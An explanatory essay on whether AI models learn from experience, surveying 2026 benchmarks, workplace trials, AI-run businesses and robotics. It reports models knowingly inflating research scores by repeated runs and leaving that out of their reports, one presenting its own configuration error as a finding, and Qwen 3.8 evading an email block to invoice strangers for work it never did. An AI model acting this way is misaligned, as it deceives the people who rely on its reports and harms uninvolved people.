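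This trend can't continue for long on the same tasks, because they are scored out of 100. A model that gained 10 points in two hours would have to gain 160 a year later. Eighteen tasks over eight months are also weak evidence for a general law. But the direction matches the *Earthborne Rangers* results from the second half of the year.

### The forecast for 2026

GPT-5.5 kept learning for 12 hours in EdgeBench but did not learn at all over 30 playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers*, probably because the feedback differs. An agent in EdgeBench can try a change, see within minutes whether its score went up, and keep whatever worked. In *Earthborne Rangers*, a bad choice of deck may lower the score only hours later, when its effects are mixed with those of many other choices, and the cards come out differently in the next playthrough. The agent also has to find out what earns points and remember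 it through several compactions. The database is closer to EdgeBench, since an agent that works out what "vrf" means can use that fact immediately.

By the middle of 2026, models could learn exact facts from experience and improve a piece of work when they got quick, clear feedback. They were bad at working out general lessons from long, confusing experience, and at writing those lessons down. Patel complained about the same weakness when he tried to coach models to help with his podcast. By the end of the year, the best models had begun to work out and write down such lessons in at least one game.

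Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The prediction was too optimistic, though it looked far worse in July than it does in December. Language models nearly matched people's improvement at an unfamiliar game over the equivalent of 20 to 40 hours of play, which is a satisfying answer to the claim that they can't learn from practice. But this doesn't solve the problem of learning a job over many months, which none of these tests lasts long enough to measure.

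Patel's forecast of early versions in 2026 and the human level five to ten years later has been more accurate so far. The 2026 date fits what happened. The forecast for the human level now looks too slow for learning a card game, but whether it is too slow for learning a job is still an open question.

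## How far the results carry over to ordinary work and the physical world

In an *ARC-AGI-3* game, the player sees the effect of each action immediately, and a bad move only adds a few extra actions. A clerk handling a customer's bankruptcy doesn't get immediate feedback and can't start over. Success at games therefore predicts success at work only where both require the same abilities, and tests from late 2026 suggest that some abilities carry over much better than others.

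### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, which built the *Earthborne Rangers* test, has also tried to hand its own staff's work to AI. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, first tried this with his own job, and the models failed every task. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a larger trial. Mantell and Stewart report that six models each had one attempt, without human help, at each of 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

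Epoch AI graded the results against the list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that it could safely leave the task to the model. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, Epoch AI tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models. These two lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

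A score of 65% is further from success than it sounds. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly met the easier ones. They say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

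The average also leaves out some progress, because Epoch AI removes a task from the test once a model can do it. For example, Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task and now partly automates it.

### An experiment cut short and a crowded chart

A model might fail at such work because it lacks local knowledge, judges badly, or doesn't learn from feedback. One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was clearly bad judgement. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Avoiding this mistake required no knowledge of Epoch AI, since the evidence of it was in Astra's own results.

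A mistake by Fable 5.1 is harder to classify. It had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style in its context, but it designed a chart with so much information that readers would have struggled to follow it. Epoch AI's own designer produced a simple one. Fable apparently didn't work out what the examples had in common, which resembles Patel's complaint that he couldn't coach models to share his taste. But a good designer who had never seen Epoch AI's work might also have noticed that the chart was too crowded.

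The models got no feedback, so the test couldn't measure whether they fail to learn from it. The October summaries also didn't include results for newly hired people who had the same materials and one attempt, so we can't tell from them whether the models are behind on the first day or would fall behind only as people learned the job.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives models plenty of feedback. It tests whether a model can invent an AI training method as good as one people have already found. The human method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Without internet access, the models had to come up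 with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. But it slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't help.

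Both models knowingly inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only briefly in its report, and Sol left its repeats out. In a game, a program counts the player's actions, so such tricks gain nothing. An employer usually has only the report, and would have to check all of it.

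Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably read about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. None of these models matched the original paper, so not knowing about SDPO can't fully explain the shortfall. Fable 5.1's decision to give up looks more like a failure to learn from feedback. A disappointing experiment can mean that the idea is bad or that the code has a bug, and a researcher with good reason to trust the idea would have looked for a bug.

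*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that models can show good research judgement. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent did the programming. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 needed only about 43% as much computing to reach the expert's score, making it 2.3 times as efficient, and a run cost roughly a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, but its whole 95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, favours the model.

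Opus 5.5 is newer than Sol and Fable 5, which may explain part of the difference. TasteVal is also an easier kind of test, because the researcher gives the model a problem and another agent turns its plans into working programs. In InnovationEval, the model has to find a promising idea, make it work and judge the result objectively. A model may therefore choose the next experiment well and still do badly at running a whole project.

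### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in hours of work for a human expert, at which it should succeed half the time. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limits of METR's tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

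In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to 400.

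A week-long task in METR's tests differs from a week of somebody's job because METR times people who have the same instructions as the model and little other knowledge of the project. Its figures therefore describe what a new employee or a freelancer could do. Suppose a newcomer needs 40 hours to repair a company's software, including 25 to learn how it works. An experienced colleague might need only 15. A model that completes this task has matched the newcomer, but the test doesn't measure the 25-hour advantage that the colleague gained by learning on the job. A long time horizon is good evidence that a fixed model can begin work at a high level, but little evidence of how it would compare with someone who had been there for six months.

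METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update therefore includes tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily train such skills by reinforcement learning, because nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

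*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between AI performance on tests and on real work is very large. It compares time horizons extrapolated from models' general test scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. For an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours would therefore manage about one hour of OpenAI's real research work.

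This is good evidence against using test scores alone to predict how much of a job a model can do, but weaker evidence about the cause. Real tasks may be harder because they require knowledge of the company, because their goals are vague, or because staff do the easy ones themselves. Naam's ratios also depend on how he converts general scores into hours, which METR didn't measure directly.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

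Running a business combines vague goals with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and ran five small online businesses, and all 15 lost money. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website, email and the ability to create assistant agents. The models had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something that people couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They could not get human help or contact strangers to find customers.

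| Model | Sales in all | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything, largely because it spent so little, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Fable lost more than twice as much but made 11 of the 12 sales, with services such as translations and same-day funeral programmes, so it was arguably better at running a business. The trial is weak evidence about whether AI can run a business, because few people make a profit within days of opening one. It also ended before the models could have learned much from their customers, since four sales give a business very little feedback.

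An earlier trial produced worse behaviour. In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described giving seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and telling them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Most of them spent most of the time asleep, in one case for more than 40 hours straight. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages to strangers, the model found another way to reach people and sent them invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

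Qwen was improvising when it got round an obstacle with a tool meant for something else. But any clerk would know not to bill strangers for things they never received, even if her only instruction was to bring in money. An agent that improvises well can do more damage than one that gets stuck if it doesn't know or doesn't respect unstated limits. Andon Labs' ban on approaching strangers may have prevented similar behaviour in the later trial, so the absence of fake invoices there doesn't show that newer models have better judgement.

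The clearest case of a missing memory comes from a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026, with an agent based on Google's Gemini as manager. The agent hired people to make the coffee, arranged the permits and ordered supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setup.

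Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot its past orders once they dropped out of its context. If so, a harness that put a list of past orders into the context before each new order would have prevented the repeats, without a model whose weights change. Forgetting wouldn't explain why the agent ordered tomatoes in the first place, though. The agent also dates from the spring, before models began to improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*.

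### Driving and housework

The café's agent left the physical work to people, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks such work shows most clearly what AI lacks. Like Sutskever, he points to teenage drivers, who he says need about 20 hours of practice, while developers of self-driving cars need enormous amounts of data. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time someone asks. LeCun argues that people can do this because they have learned how the physical world behaves by watching it and acting in it, and that text doesn't contain enough of this knowledge.

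His comparison is mostly about how quickly a system learns and what it learns from. It doesn't directly show that a system must keep learning after release. If a developer could give a robot a child's understanding of plates, water and gravity before release, the robot might be able to clear a stranger's table without updating its weights.

Robots had begun to do something like this by April 2025, when the company Physical Intelligence presented a model called π0.5. Robots using it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though not reliably. The company had collected examples in about a hundred other homes. The result contradicts the strong claim that a robot must practise in each new home before it can do anything useful there. It doesn't answer LeCun's point about efficiency, because the robots needed examples from that many homes and still made mistakes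 that a child wouldn't, although the child has also had ten years of practice at picking things up.

By the end of 2025, Waymo's self-driving cars were carrying passengers without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. A car can therefore drive in a new city without learning to drive again, but Waymo first maps the streets in detail and tests its cars there. The map serves as an external memory that the company prepares for the car, whereas a teenager who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive in Atlanta on the first day without such a map.

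The 20 hours in LeCun's example also produce only a beginner, and beginners have far more accidents than experienced drivers. A company that wants to remove the driver needs much higher reliability. If a car passes 500 junctions a day and handles 99.9% of them correctly, it will make a mistake every two days on average. An instructor in the next seat could correct it, but an empty car has nobody to do so. Much of the extra data may go into reducing such rare mistakes, which a teenager's first 20 hours don't teach her to avoid either.

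### Telling the explanations apart

Patel would say that models fall short at work because they don't learn on the job, but they might instead lack information, perceive badly or make too many mistakes. Most of the failures at Epoch AI and in InnovationEval fit the last explanation better, because they occurred at the first attempt or within a single project, before months of experience could have made a difference. The café fits Patel's explanation better, although its agent needed better records more than a new way of learning.

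Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing about a task at a time and seeing whether the model then succeeds:

| Change | What was missing if the model now succeeds |
|---|---|
| An experienced employee writes down everything relevant to the task | information |
| The model makes ten fresh attempts, and at least a few are good enough | reliability |
| A robot receives the exact position of every object instead of camera images | perception |

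A model that fails even with a full briefing, accurate perception and many attempts probably lacks the skill itself. An employer could test whether the model can learn that skill at work by comparing it with new employees over six months and giving them all the same corrections. A second copy of the model would do the same tasks with its notes wiped each evening.

If the model started level with the new employees and then fell behind, it would lack continual learning, as Patel says. If it started well behind but improved as fast as they did, it would lack starting skill, which a better release might fix. If the copy without notes did as well as the copy with them, the notes would be useless.

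Epoch AI already has most of what such a trial needs: real tasks, a written standard and staff who can recognise good work. It would still need to show the models their marks, set them similar tasks every week, and grade its next few recruits the same way.
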